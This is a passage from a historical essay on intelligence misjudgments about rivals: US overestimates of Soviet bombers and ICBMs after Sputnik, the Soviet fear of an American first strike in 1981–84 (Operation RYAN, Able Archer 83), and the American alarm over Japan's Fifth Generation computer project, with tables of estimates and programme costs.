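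The bomber gap does not fit well with the simple hypothesis that frontrunners underestimate their rivals. The United States had been the stronger nuclear power for a decade, and *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) describes the supposed Soviet bomber fleet as the first real challenge to that superiority since the Second World War. Yet the Americans overestimated the fleet fivefold, only a few years after underestimating how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The shock of the 1949 Soviet test may have made underestimates seem more dangerous, but the American lead cannot explain errors in both directions.

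### Sputnik and the missile estimates

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM. On 4 October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had not yet done either. In November a committee that President Dwight Eisenhower had asked for advice on early warning and civil defence finished the Gaither report, which was secret but soon became public knowledge. It warned of a year of maximum danger, which Kaplan remembered as 1961, when Soviet missiles might destroy so many American bombers on the ground that the United States could not retaliate in strength.

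Before Sputnik, American analysts expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Garthoff calls the estimates that followed Sputnik a "somewhat panicked reaction".

The table compares the main estimates with later counts. The figures for 1960 come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, which counts two Soviet ICBMs deployed by the end of that year. Most of the others come from a CIA history, reprinted by Bird and Bird, that lists four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961 and 91 in mid-1963. The last estimate comes from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review.

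| Date of estimate | Estimator | Period estimated | Soviet ICBMs expected | Later count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | CIA | 1960 | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 1960 | 500 | 2 | 250 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | End of 1960 | 36 | 2 | 18 |
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 | 35–50 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | Mid-1961 | 185 | 4 | 46 |
| August 1960 | CIA | Mid-1963 | 400 | 91 | 4.4 |
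| August 1960 | Air Force | Mid-1963 | 700 | 91 | 7.7 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | Mid-1963 | 200 | 91 | 2.2 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | 4 | 12.5–25 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | Mid-1961 | At least 120 | 4 | At least 30 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | Mid-1961 | "A few" | 4 | About 1 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | September 1961 | 10–25 | 4 | 2.5–6.3 |

The sources disagree about the details. Garthoff attributes both late-1957 figures to that December's joint estimate, which projected 100 ICBMs for mid-1959, while the Arms Control Association attributes them to the CIA and the Air Force. If the Soviet Union had four ICBMs in 1960 instead of two, the first two ratios fall to 25 and 125. In every case, only the Army and Navy's June 1961 figure was close.

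The Air Force's ratio was much smaller for mid-1963 than for mid-1961, but its overshoot grew from 181 missiles to 609.

In June 1961, the agencies were estimating how many missiles the Soviet Union had that month, not forecasting a future number, and even the bottom of their joint range was more than twelve times too high.

The Air Force's February 1960 figure for mid-1961 was within the joint range, and the Air Force disagreed with the other agencies mostly about later years. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, thought the Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority. The joint estimate was based on the assumption that they would stop at a force big enough to deter an attack or to strike first if they expected one.

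### How the analysts reached their numbers

American analysts knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests, because they could track the flights and photograph the test range, but they knew little about production or deployment. The CIA (1961) explained in the June estimate that analysts could count bombers from good information on factories and air units, but had to rely much more on indirect evidence for missiles. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, admitted in a February 1961 note that "we do not know precisely how many ICBMs the USSR now has". He would have preferred to give no number, but he thought the weapon was too important to leave one out.

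Analysts filled some of the gaps in their knowledge with American experience. The February 1960 estimate ranged from the output of one missile factory to the output of two. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* cites the historian Lawrence Freedman's finding that forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles a year were based on what American industry could do. This mirror-imaging of industrial capacity left out whether Soviet leaders would choose to use that capacity.

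American experience also supplied the best evidence against the high numbers. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, the CIA officials in charge of the missile estimates, asked American contractors what it took to deploy ICBMs. They calculated that a Soviet force of 500 would need many factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million, but they found no trace of such an effort. Gaps in U-2 coverage could explain why nobody had seen the launch sites, but not why there was no sign of the workforce. This baffled Proctor and Inlow, but the CIA's forecast for mid-1963 stayed at about 400.

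In November 1958 the Hyland panel, a group of missile experts who advised the CIA's director, expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies stopped describing it as a crash programme, but they still disagreed about the reason for a long pause in testing. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the Soviets had run into problems, while the Air Force thought they had solved them and were already deploying missiles.

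The CIA, Army and Navy were right about the problems. The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed huge launch facilities. Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better design. But SS-6 tests continued, so American analysts kept assuming the Soviets would deploy it widely.

Worst-case estimating added to the error. Until January 1960, the Pentagon told Congress how many missiles the Soviets could build. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that they could soon have a three-to-one lead. The following January his successor, Thomas Gates, presented a forecast of what the Soviets would probably build and said that there was no missile gap. After years of hearing the worst case, members of Congress distrusted the new forecast. Senator Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, was suspicious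 of the change, and his committees questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, about the reason for it.

But the new figures were also far too high. The CIA forecast 36 missiles by the end of 1960, while the Arms Control Association counts two. Deliberate hedging therefore explains only part of the overestimate, although some caution probably remained in the "probable" figures. According to the CIA review, analysts refused to treat a lack of evidence of deployment as evidence that there was none. That was reasonable while most of the Soviet Union had not been photographed, but it meant that finding no deployed missiles could not lower the estimate.

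### Who benefited from a large Soviet force

The Air Force operated the American bombers and most of the long-range missiles, so a larger Soviet threat was a reason to give it more of both. It kept its own long list of suspected Soviet launch sites, and early in 1960 it briefed the heads of the other agencies without first sharing the data behind its case. An interagency group eventually got the list and examined about 95 locations. It confirmed only the known test range and found no probable sites elsewhere. Later that year, the Air Force still raised its forecasts.

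The Arms Control Association cautions that the Air Force's motives are hard to establish, although it clearly benefited from high estimates of Soviet missiles. The Army and Navy also had something to gain from their lower estimates, because they competed with the Air Force for money and a smaller Soviet missile force weakened its claim to that money. Their estimates were the most accurate, but that doesn't prove their analysis was better.

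The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimates. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Khrushchev also bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

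The historian Timothy Naftali, another member of the Kennedy Library panel, said that Khrushchev had decided in late 1959 to cut conventional forces and rely on missiles that would take years to develop. He knew that his country was behind and feared that the United States would exploit this. According to the historian John Prados, Khrushchev had a spy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an American officer who could read the American estimates. Khrushchev could therefore have known that his bluff was working.

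The 1960 presidential election spread the belief further. The Democratic candidate, Senator John F. Kennedy, said on television that October that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association notes that Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials were telling Congress. The agencies had already made their highest estimates by the end of 1957, but the campaign made the supposed gap much harder to question. Naftali pointed out that a president without good intelligence could not easily tell voters that Khrushchev was bluffing.

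As president, Kennedy discussed the episode with Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in a conversation that the White House secretly recorded. McNamara said that well-meaning but emotional people in the Pentagon had created a myth. Kennedy joked that he had helped spread it.

### How satellites and the September 1961 estimate ended it

The missile gap was hard to disprove because American intelligence had to rule out large missile deployments anywhere in a country as large as the Soviet Union. U-2 flights covered too little of it, and they stopped on 1 May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers's plane as he flew to photograph suspected launch sites.

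In August 1960 the first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In December another satellite photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for the British and Americans, told them that the missile gap was a hoax.

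The agencies cut their estimates in June 1961 but wrote that they could not tell whether they had found so few missiles because their coverage was poor or because there were few to find. Clearer photographs that summer showed two launch complexes, and in early September the Hyland panel concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads. The joint estimate of 21 September put the number at 10 to 25.

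The final drop in the estimates took about three months, and the whole correction took thirteen months from the first satellite photographs. That was quick compared with how slowly the CIA accepted evidence of Soviet uranium production in the 1940s, which suggests that most of the agencies had been wrong mainly because they had little evidence. The Air Force still dissented in September, predicting that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap and then expand much faster than the other agencies expected.

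The new count also undermined beliefs about what the Soviets wanted. Kaplan said that CIA analysts had hesitated to accept low numbers because a force of 40 or 50 missiles could not threaten a disarming first strike, which nearly everyone thought was the Soviet aim. Belfield's essay also discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. Ellsberg had believed in the missile gap and feared a Soviet surprise attack. In 1961 he learned that the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs and concluded that it had not been racing for a first strike.

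The American build-up nevertheless continued. After Sputnik, the government had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, which already had budgets and backers. The Soviet Union was also about to deploy better missiles, so the new estimates still projected growth in its forces. The Soviet Union had 38 launchers in mid-1962 and 209 by the mid-1960s. Before the correction, Kennedy had argued that if the country was going to be wrong, it should be wrong on the side of security. By the early 1960s, some American officials were highly confident that their forces could disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. The Gaither report had warned that the Soviet Union might become able to do this to the United States.

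McNamara later argued that American planning in the 1950s had driven the Soviet build-up. By 1971 the Soviet Union had about 1,450 ICBMs, the number that the Air Force had once predicted for 1966. The Strategy Bridge rejects McNamara's argument and faults him for assuming that Soviet planners reasoned like American ones. It notes that the Soviet Union spent more on air defence than on strategic offensive forces from 1945 to the early 1960s. This spending weakens the idea that Soviet planners simply copied each American move, but it doesn't show that the American build-up had no effect.

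### What the British saw in the same evidence

British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans. O'Daly thinks the United States very probably shared data from its radar in Turkey, which tracked Soviet missile tests. In 1959 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee wrote that the Russians were still ahead of the West in developing ballistic rockets. American analysts also believed the West was behind in rocketry, but the two groups disagreed about how many long-range weapons the Soviets were building.

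The British were less alarmed about bombers. In 1956 they expected the Soviet long-range force to have 200 bombers by mid-1957 and 400 by mid-1958, while the Americans expected 350 and 600. In 1959 the British expected 200 heavy bombers by 1961. All of these estimates exceeded Garthoff's maximum of 150, but the British ones were consistently closer.

British estimates of Soviet missiles were more accurate than American ones mostly on timing. In 1959 the British thought the first Soviet ICBMs could be available between 1961 and 1963, while the American agencies assumed the Soviets would have ten ready by January 1960. The British also saw no evidence of large-scale production. They dismissed Soviet press reports of a missile with a range of 8,000 nautical miles because their own intelligence did not support the claim, and noted that Khrushchev often exaggerated.

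The longer British forecasts were not much better than the American ones. In May 1959 the British thought the Soviets might have "hundreds" of ICBMs by 1962, at least five times the 38 launchers counted in the summer of 1962. The joint American estimate of February 1960 was seven to nine times too high for the same date. In February 1962, using satellite photographs and Penkovsky's documents, the British forecast 85 to 100 ICBMs for 1963, and the later count was 91.

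British estimates of medium-range missiles, which could hit Britain from Eastern Europe or the western Soviet Union, were poor for most of the period. In October 1959 the Committee studied reports of special railway wagons in East Germany, some of them for liquid oxygen, a propellant for the missiles. It calculated that there was enough oxygen for 100 missiles with a range of 650 nautical miles, and suggested that the Soviets might have a total of 700 to 800 missiles of this type. In 1962, with much better evidence, it put all Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles at 280 to 310. The earlier figure looks much too high for a single type, although the two are not strictly comparable, because the second was based on launch sites and one site could fire more than one missile.

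These estimates influenced British policy. Harold Macmillan's government cancelled its Blue Streak ballistic missile partly because of intelligence that O'Daly says later proved inaccurate.

### Standing or working assumptions

British estimates of Soviet missiles are evidence against the idea that the missile gap came mainly from believing the West was behind. If that belief had inflated American estimates, it should have inflated British ones about as much. The estimates differed because the analysts made different assumptions about what would follow a successful test. The British expected a long delay before deployment and looked for signs of mass production, while American agencies tended to assume that the Soviets would deploy as many missiles as possible, as soon as possible.

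The analysts' errors also depended on which weapons threatened their own country. The British misjudged Soviet medium-range missiles, which could strike Britain with no radar warning, but they did not expect the Soviets to use ICBMs against them. The Americans overestimated the heavy bombers that could reach the United States, while Garthoff reports that they underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force from 1954 to 1957. The same agencies made these opposite errors at the same time, so their country's standing relative to the Soviet Union cannot explain both.

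One explanation is worst-case estimating, since analysts would hedge most against weapons aimed at their own cities. Another is mirror-imaging. American planners thought mainly about intercontinental war and expected the Soviets to do the same, but Soviet planners worried more about another invasion from Central Europe.

Organisational interest is harder to rule out. In 1960 Field Marshal Sir Gerald Templer reviewed British military intelligence and doubted that any air force could assess rockets impartially, since they threatened its reason for existing. The Air Ministry rejected this as a slur. If Templer was right, the Royal Air Force had a motive to play down Soviet missiles, while the American Air Force, which was building missiles, had a motive to play them up. Britain's lower estimates might then have been closer to the truth partly because of bias.

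The strongest case for status distortion is the American reaction to Sputnik, when analysts moved the expected date of the first Soviet ICBMs about two years earlier. O'Daly finds no comparable panic in Britain, which had lived through German rocket attacks and was already within range of Soviet weapons. Americans were used to leading, and seeing the Soviets launch a satellite first may have pushed their estimates too far. But Sputnik was also evidence about Soviet rockets, so some revision was justified. The records do not show how much of the two-year shift came from the evidence and how much from the shock.

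## The Soviet fear of an American first strike, 1981–1984

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders told their intelligence services that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. Nobody has found evidence that President Ronald Reagan's government intended one. The Soviet fear resembles present-day beliefs about China's readiness to take risks over AI because both concern a rival's risk tolerance, whereas the missile gap was a mistake about how many weapons a rival had.

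Historians disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015, concluded that key leaders genuinely believed in the danger of an American first strike. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, by the historian Simon Miles, draws on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records and argues that Soviet leaders in 1983 did not expect an attack.

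### Why Soviet leaders thought they were falling behind

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons, but a surprise attack could have destroyed many of them before launch. Only the missiles in underground silos could be launched within a few minutes. No bombers were on alert, and only 15 to 18 per cent of missile submarines were usually at sea. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that after an American surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required.

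New American weapons seemed likely to make this worse. The MX and Trident D-5 missiles were accurate enough to threaten silos. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Miles writes that Soviet and allied leaders feared that accurate missiles would destroy most Soviet weapons and the new defence would stop the rest.

NATO was also preparing to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983. The Soviets calculated that these would cut Moscow's warning of an attack to about eight minutes. But Soviet and allied sources put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres, about 1.4 times its real range of 1,800, which was too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

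The leaders' pessimism extended to the economy. In February 1981 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of foreign intelligence at the KGB, the Soviet security service, told his officers about poor harvests, bad planning and a lack of discipline. Technical advisers persuaded the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, that the country would keep falling behind in economic power and science. A 1981 KGB estimate of the Soviet position differed drastically from those of the 1970s, according to *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations* (Fischer, 1996).

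Much of this evidence came from the Soviet Union's own farms, factories and radars, so the leaders' belief that they were behind did not depend only on guesses about the United States. That makes the case a better test of status distortion than the missile gap. But most senior commanders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, which gave them another strong reason to plan for the worst.

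### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Andropov told a KGB conference that Reagan's government was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He made getting warning of an attack the KGB's top priority. The project was called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack, or VRYAN when the word for "surprise" was included.

In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London office and others in NATO countries a standing order to uncover preparations for an attack. Headquarters assumed that seven to ten days would pass between a decision to attack and the strike itself, so officers had to recognise the preparations within that time. They had to report every two weeks even if they had learned nothing new.

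Some signs on the KGB's lists were obviously linked to war, such as extra maintenance of nuclear missiles or protective suits being issued to troops. Others were much weaker evidence, such as full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock, museums closing to move their collections, and movements of gold and rare paintings.

Many of these things happen in peacetime for ordinary reasons. The KGB's London office reported a local campaign for blood donors, and in March 1984 headquarters praised that report as especially interesting. The same month, London sent a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. An officer had found the story in a British newspaper, but KGB reports usually left out such sources.

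Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that KGB posts abroad had to pass on alarming information even if they doubted it. None of the London officers who concentrated on RYAN believed an attack was close, and two told their chief that Moscow was wrong. Like their superiors, these officers came from the country that was behind, but they could see the ordinary life that the reports left out.

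The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the result a self-reinforcing cycle, in which worried leaders demanded more reports and those reports worried them further.

A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that headquarters watches for 20 independent signs, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary month and a 50 per cent chance in the month before an attack. In an ordinary month about two will appear. Each is five times as likely before an attack, so an analyst who hears only about those two will multiply the odds of an attack by 25. An analyst who also counts the 18 missing signs will multiply the odds by

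$$5^2 \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{18} \approx 0.0006$$

The full evidence lowers the odds of an attack by a factor of about 1,600, while the alarming part alone raises them by a factor of 25. The error comes from what the officers send, so even an unbiased analyst who calculates correctly can make it. The reports due every two weeks could in principle have supplied the missing evidence, but London often failed to send them.

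### A score for the balance of power

The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer judge the balance without one, which was also a good argument for a larger budget. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model combined tens of thousands of weighted military, political and economic factors, based on what Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered the data, and the Politburo received results once a month.

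The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The board also recorded a claim that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. It found no evidence that the model was tied to war plans, or that the Politburo had made any plans based on the model's results.

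Because the American score was fixed, the Soviet score could fall without the Soviet Union getting weaker. If Soviet power stayed the same while American power grew by a third, a Soviet score of 60 would fall to 45.

The KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. The further behind they believed the Soviet Union was, the more risk they expected American leaders to take, so a bad year for the Soviet economy could make an American attack look more likely even if nothing had changed in Washington. The assumption was doubtful, because the United States had not attacked the Soviet Union when it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949.

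Mirror-imaging may have made the premise more believable. Soviet military writers thought that the side that launched a mass nuclear strike first would have an overwhelming advantage. Soviet forces had also used exercises as cover for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. Officers trained to think this way could easily imagine NATO doing the same.

### Able Archer 83

US-Soviet relations were very poor by late 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and in October the United States invaded Grenada, a Caribbean island where communists had just seized power. The first Pershing II missiles were due to arrive before the end of the year.

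From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cites a US Air Force report to correct an earlier account that gave the dates as 2 to 11 November. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons, and NATO responded with limited nuclear strikes and then an all-out attack. That year's exercise tested new release procedures and took the imaginary forces through each stage of alert, whereas in earlier years they had started at a high level of alert.

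The Soviet Union watched this exercise more closely than earlier ones. It flew more than 36 intelligence missions. From 4 to 10 November it suspended nearly all other flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Gordievsky recalled an urgent telegram from 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases.

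Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the raised alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. He did not know about the Soviet fears. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board considered his advice fortunate but ill-informed.

The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had worried the Soviets, but said the depth of their concern was "difficult to gauge". American intelligence had seen no sign of the large-scale mobilisation it would have expected before a Soviet attack.

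### How American intelligence judged the fear

The Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities*, a special National Intelligence Estimate issued in May 1984, stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The analysts had found no general preparations for war and no tone of fear in Soviet diplomatic messages. They also cited Soviet restraint, such as the mild reaction when a Soviet tanker hit a mine off Nicaragua. They thought Soviet talk of war was mainly propaganda to discredit American policy and the new missiles in Europe.

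The analysts did think that Soviet leaders were seriously worried about the American arms build-up over the longer term, and they conceded that fear of a near-future attack was "conceivable". They lacked good information about the leaders' state of mind, decision-making in the Kremlin, and how the Soviets read American exercises. Nobody had compared American and Soviet military movements in detail. Even so, the analysts said they were confident in their conclusion, and a second estimate that August repeated it.

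William Casey, the director of central intelligence, had meanwhile sent Reagan a different assessment. Casey's warning staff stressed how much the Soviets were giving up. The Soviet army had stopped lending trucks for the harvest, and a tractor factory had begun to make tanks. These measures reduced the country's supply of food and consumer goods, which made the fear behind them more believable than propaganda alone would have.

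The American error, if it was one, probably came more from mirror-imaging than from a belief about who was ahead. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American attack, because he knew the idea was preposterous.

After Gordievsky defected to Britain in July 1985, the Americans received a fuller account of RYAN. In 1988, about four years after the first estimate, American analysts accepted that the project had come from real concern among Soviet leaders. But they put this conclusion in a tightly restricted annex, while a more widely read estimate that December repeated the old doubts. In January 1989 Perroots wrote a letter of protest that led to the board's investigation.

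The board thought that the 1984 analysts should have set out several explanations, estimated how likely each was, and asked how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. Suppose that dismissing a genuine Soviet fear would be nine times as harmful as believing in a false one. Then the United States should have taken precautions, such as scaling back provocative exercises, if there was more than a one-in-ten chance that the fear was genuine. An analyst could think the fear was probably propaganda and still recommend caution.

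The board's method was also open to question. It accepted that some of the strange Soviet behaviour had harmless explanations but treated the incidents as a single pattern, whereas the 1984 analysts had explained most of them one at a time. Jervis warned that evidence is easier to dismiss when taken piece by piece. But collecting only unusual events risks repeating the mistake of RYAN, since some of a large country's military activity will always look unusual.

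### How close war came

The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that publishes declassified documents, obtained the board's report and announced that the war scare had been real. Miles replies that Western officials may have sincerely believed this but been wrong about Moscow. The claim that Able Archer nearly caused a war rests mostly on Gordievsky's memory, and nobody has found the telegram. The documents he smuggled out show that RYAN existed but do not link it to the exercise.

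Miles also argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. About a month before the exercise, Kryuchkov told East German intelligence that the basic decisions had yet to be made. The Soviet bloc's intelligence services did not settle their final list of 292 indicators until 1986. This timeline is hard to reconcile with the board's account of a computer model whose results had been going to the Politburo for years. The two accounts may describe different parts of the project, if the scoring of national strength was working well before the system for processing warning signs.

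But the February 1983 order shows that officers in London were already looking for signs of an attack. The Politburo could not have learned from an unfinished computer system that war was imminent, but the reports sent to Moscow could still have worried the people who read them.

The best evidence against a near miss is how Soviet leaders behaved. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but when it met on 15 and 24 November, after Able Archer, it dealt mainly with domestic business. East German officers knew the exercise's scenario beforehand, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Earlier, on 26 September, a Soviet satellite system had reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted this immediately, which would be surprising if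 it had been expecting an attack.

The end of the Soviet alert is harder to interpret. Miles says it came on 9 November, the day the exercise scenario turned to nuclear weapons, when commanders who feared an attack would have stayed on alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board says the alert had evidently ended by 11 November, the last day of the exercise, which would fit fear of an attack better.

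Former Soviet officials mostly deny that they expected an attack, but their later testimony may be unreliable. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior general, said in 1991 that "war was not considered imminent". But the board had a 1984 report that he had called war "imminent" and compared the situation in Europe to the weeks before the German invasion. Either Akhromeyev's memory or the report could be wrong.

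Andropov also said different things to different people. In July 1981, two months after his speech to the KGB, he told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to win without fighting. If that was his best guess, RYAN looks like a worst-case precaution, similar to Groves's refusal in 1944 to rule out a German bomb.

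The documents establish that RYAN existed, what officers were told to look for, and that Soviet leaders thought the balance of power was moving against them. They do not show that the leaders mistook Able Archer for a real attack or considered striking first. The 1984 estimate may have been right about Soviet leaders, but the evidence behind it did not justify its confidence.

Fear of an attack also faded before the Soviet position improved. The model's score had dropped to 45 by 1984, and the economy was too weak to match the American build-up. By the middle of that year, KGB officers returning to London from Moscow reported that the main worry was now an American breakthrough in weapons technology. By early 1985 the KGB no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously. Its leaders evidently still believed they were behind, so that belief alone cannot explain why they had expected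 an attack. By then, more than two years had passed without an attack, and two of the officials most suspicious of the United States had gone. Nikolai Ogarkov lost his post as chief of the General Staff in 1984, and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, died that December.

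## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1982–1992

Soviet leaders who feared an American first strike believed that their country was falling behind. In the early 1980s many Americans feared that Japan, an ally and commercial rival, would overtake the United States, even though the United States was ahead. Japan's government had announced a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, and some American experts warned that it could make Japan the world's dominant industrial power. The project's computers reached their planned speed, but its applications never got beyond demonstrations.

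### What Japan set out to build

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Each earlier generation of computers had used a new kind of component, such as the transistor, and the name implied another major advance. In 1982 the ministry and the country's computer manufacturers set up a research institute, ICOT, to do the work.

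Most computers then did arithmetic, one step at a time. The planners expected future machines to reason from stored knowledge instead. According to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, they made logical inference the basic operation and combined it with parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once.

For example, a programmer might supply the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the facts that Aiko is Kenji's parent and Kenji is Yumi's. If a user asks who Yumi's grandparent is, the machine can search for steps that connect the rule and facts to the question, to work out that Aiko is. When several rules might apply, different processors can try them at the same time.

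A typical workstation could make about 100,000 logical inferences a second. The planners wanted between 100 million and a billion. They allowed three years for basic research, four for building the parts and three for completing a prototype.

The project was fairly small. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a total cost of ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and a staff of around 100 young engineers. Other estimates of the cost range from $320 million to $500 million, partly because the yen's value changed greatly during the decade. According to the encyclopedia article *Fifth Generation Computer*, the project's annual spending was less than 1 per cent of what the electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research and development.

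### How Americans read the plan

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, did more than anyone to spread the alarm. He had pioneered expert systems, programs that store the rules a specialist such as a doctor or chemist uses to make decisions. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, recounts that the Japanese planners consulted Feigenbaum and invited him to speak at the Tokyo conference, where he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. As soon as he got home, he began touring American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

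In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge would soon matter more than material resources, and that Japan, which had few resources, had no choice but to dominate the computer industry. They concluded that Japan was using the project to try to become "the dominant industrial power in the world", and that the United States needed a large national project of its own. They warned that if the United States did nothing, it might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". The magazine Compute! (1983) called the book "a call to arms" and repeated its claim that Japan had begun a ten-year crash programme, although the project, with about 100 engineers, was small for such a programme.

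According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), many American computer scientists thought Feigenbaum was exaggerating, but Congress took him seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, reminded DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, what Japan had done to the American car industry and said "it is going to happen in computers". DARPA had asked for $50 million to start a new computing programme, and Battista recommended spending substantially more.

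Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had made a similar argument in the programme's first written proposal, in September 1982. Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, and Kahn wanted to prevent the same happening in AI, "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was less worried. He thought Japan mainly wanted machine translation and had chosen a poor technical path. After visiting Japan, he and Kahn both judged it far behind the United States in AI. But the threat was useful for raising money. Cooper later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for this argument.

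Garvey warns that after the Japanese project disappointed, many Americans claimed they had never believed in the threat, so Cooper's account may be partly hindsight. But the American programme's early history supports Cooper. Kahn suggested the programme to him in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its own project, because he thought American computer research was short of money and ready for big advances. In the May 1983 draft, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival, but the main fields of research stayed the same.

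### What governments and companies spent

DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), requested $50 million for the first year, $95 million for the second and $150 million for the third, and estimated a total cost of about $600 million over five years. It promised machines that could see, understand speech and reason, with three military uses: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. On 8 December 1983, President Reagan signed the law that funded it.

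American companies organised their own response. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of Control Data Corporation, invited eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida, partly because the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos had been warning them about Japan. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), whose members pooled research on chip design, computer architecture and software. MCC opened in September 1983, and by 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget of almost $70 million a year.

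Japan invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project, but Britain started the Alvey Programme instead. The European Community funded a larger programme, ESPRIT, which Garvey says was inspired by the size of the American one. The table uses Garvey's figures for Alvey and ESPRIT, and Roland and Shiman's for the American programmes.

| Programme | Who paid | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | 1982–1992 | $417 million |
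| MCC | American companies | 1983–1991 | $300 million |
| Strategic Computing | Pentagon | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| Alvey | Britain | 1984–1990 | $500 million |
| ESPRIT | European Community | Five years from 1984 | $1.5 billion |

The four responses together cost about $3.3 billion, roughly eight times as much as the Japanese project. That total overstates how much governments spent because of the alarm, since the responses covered much more than reasoning machines and governments would probably have paid for some of the work anyway.

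### What the project had achieved by 1992

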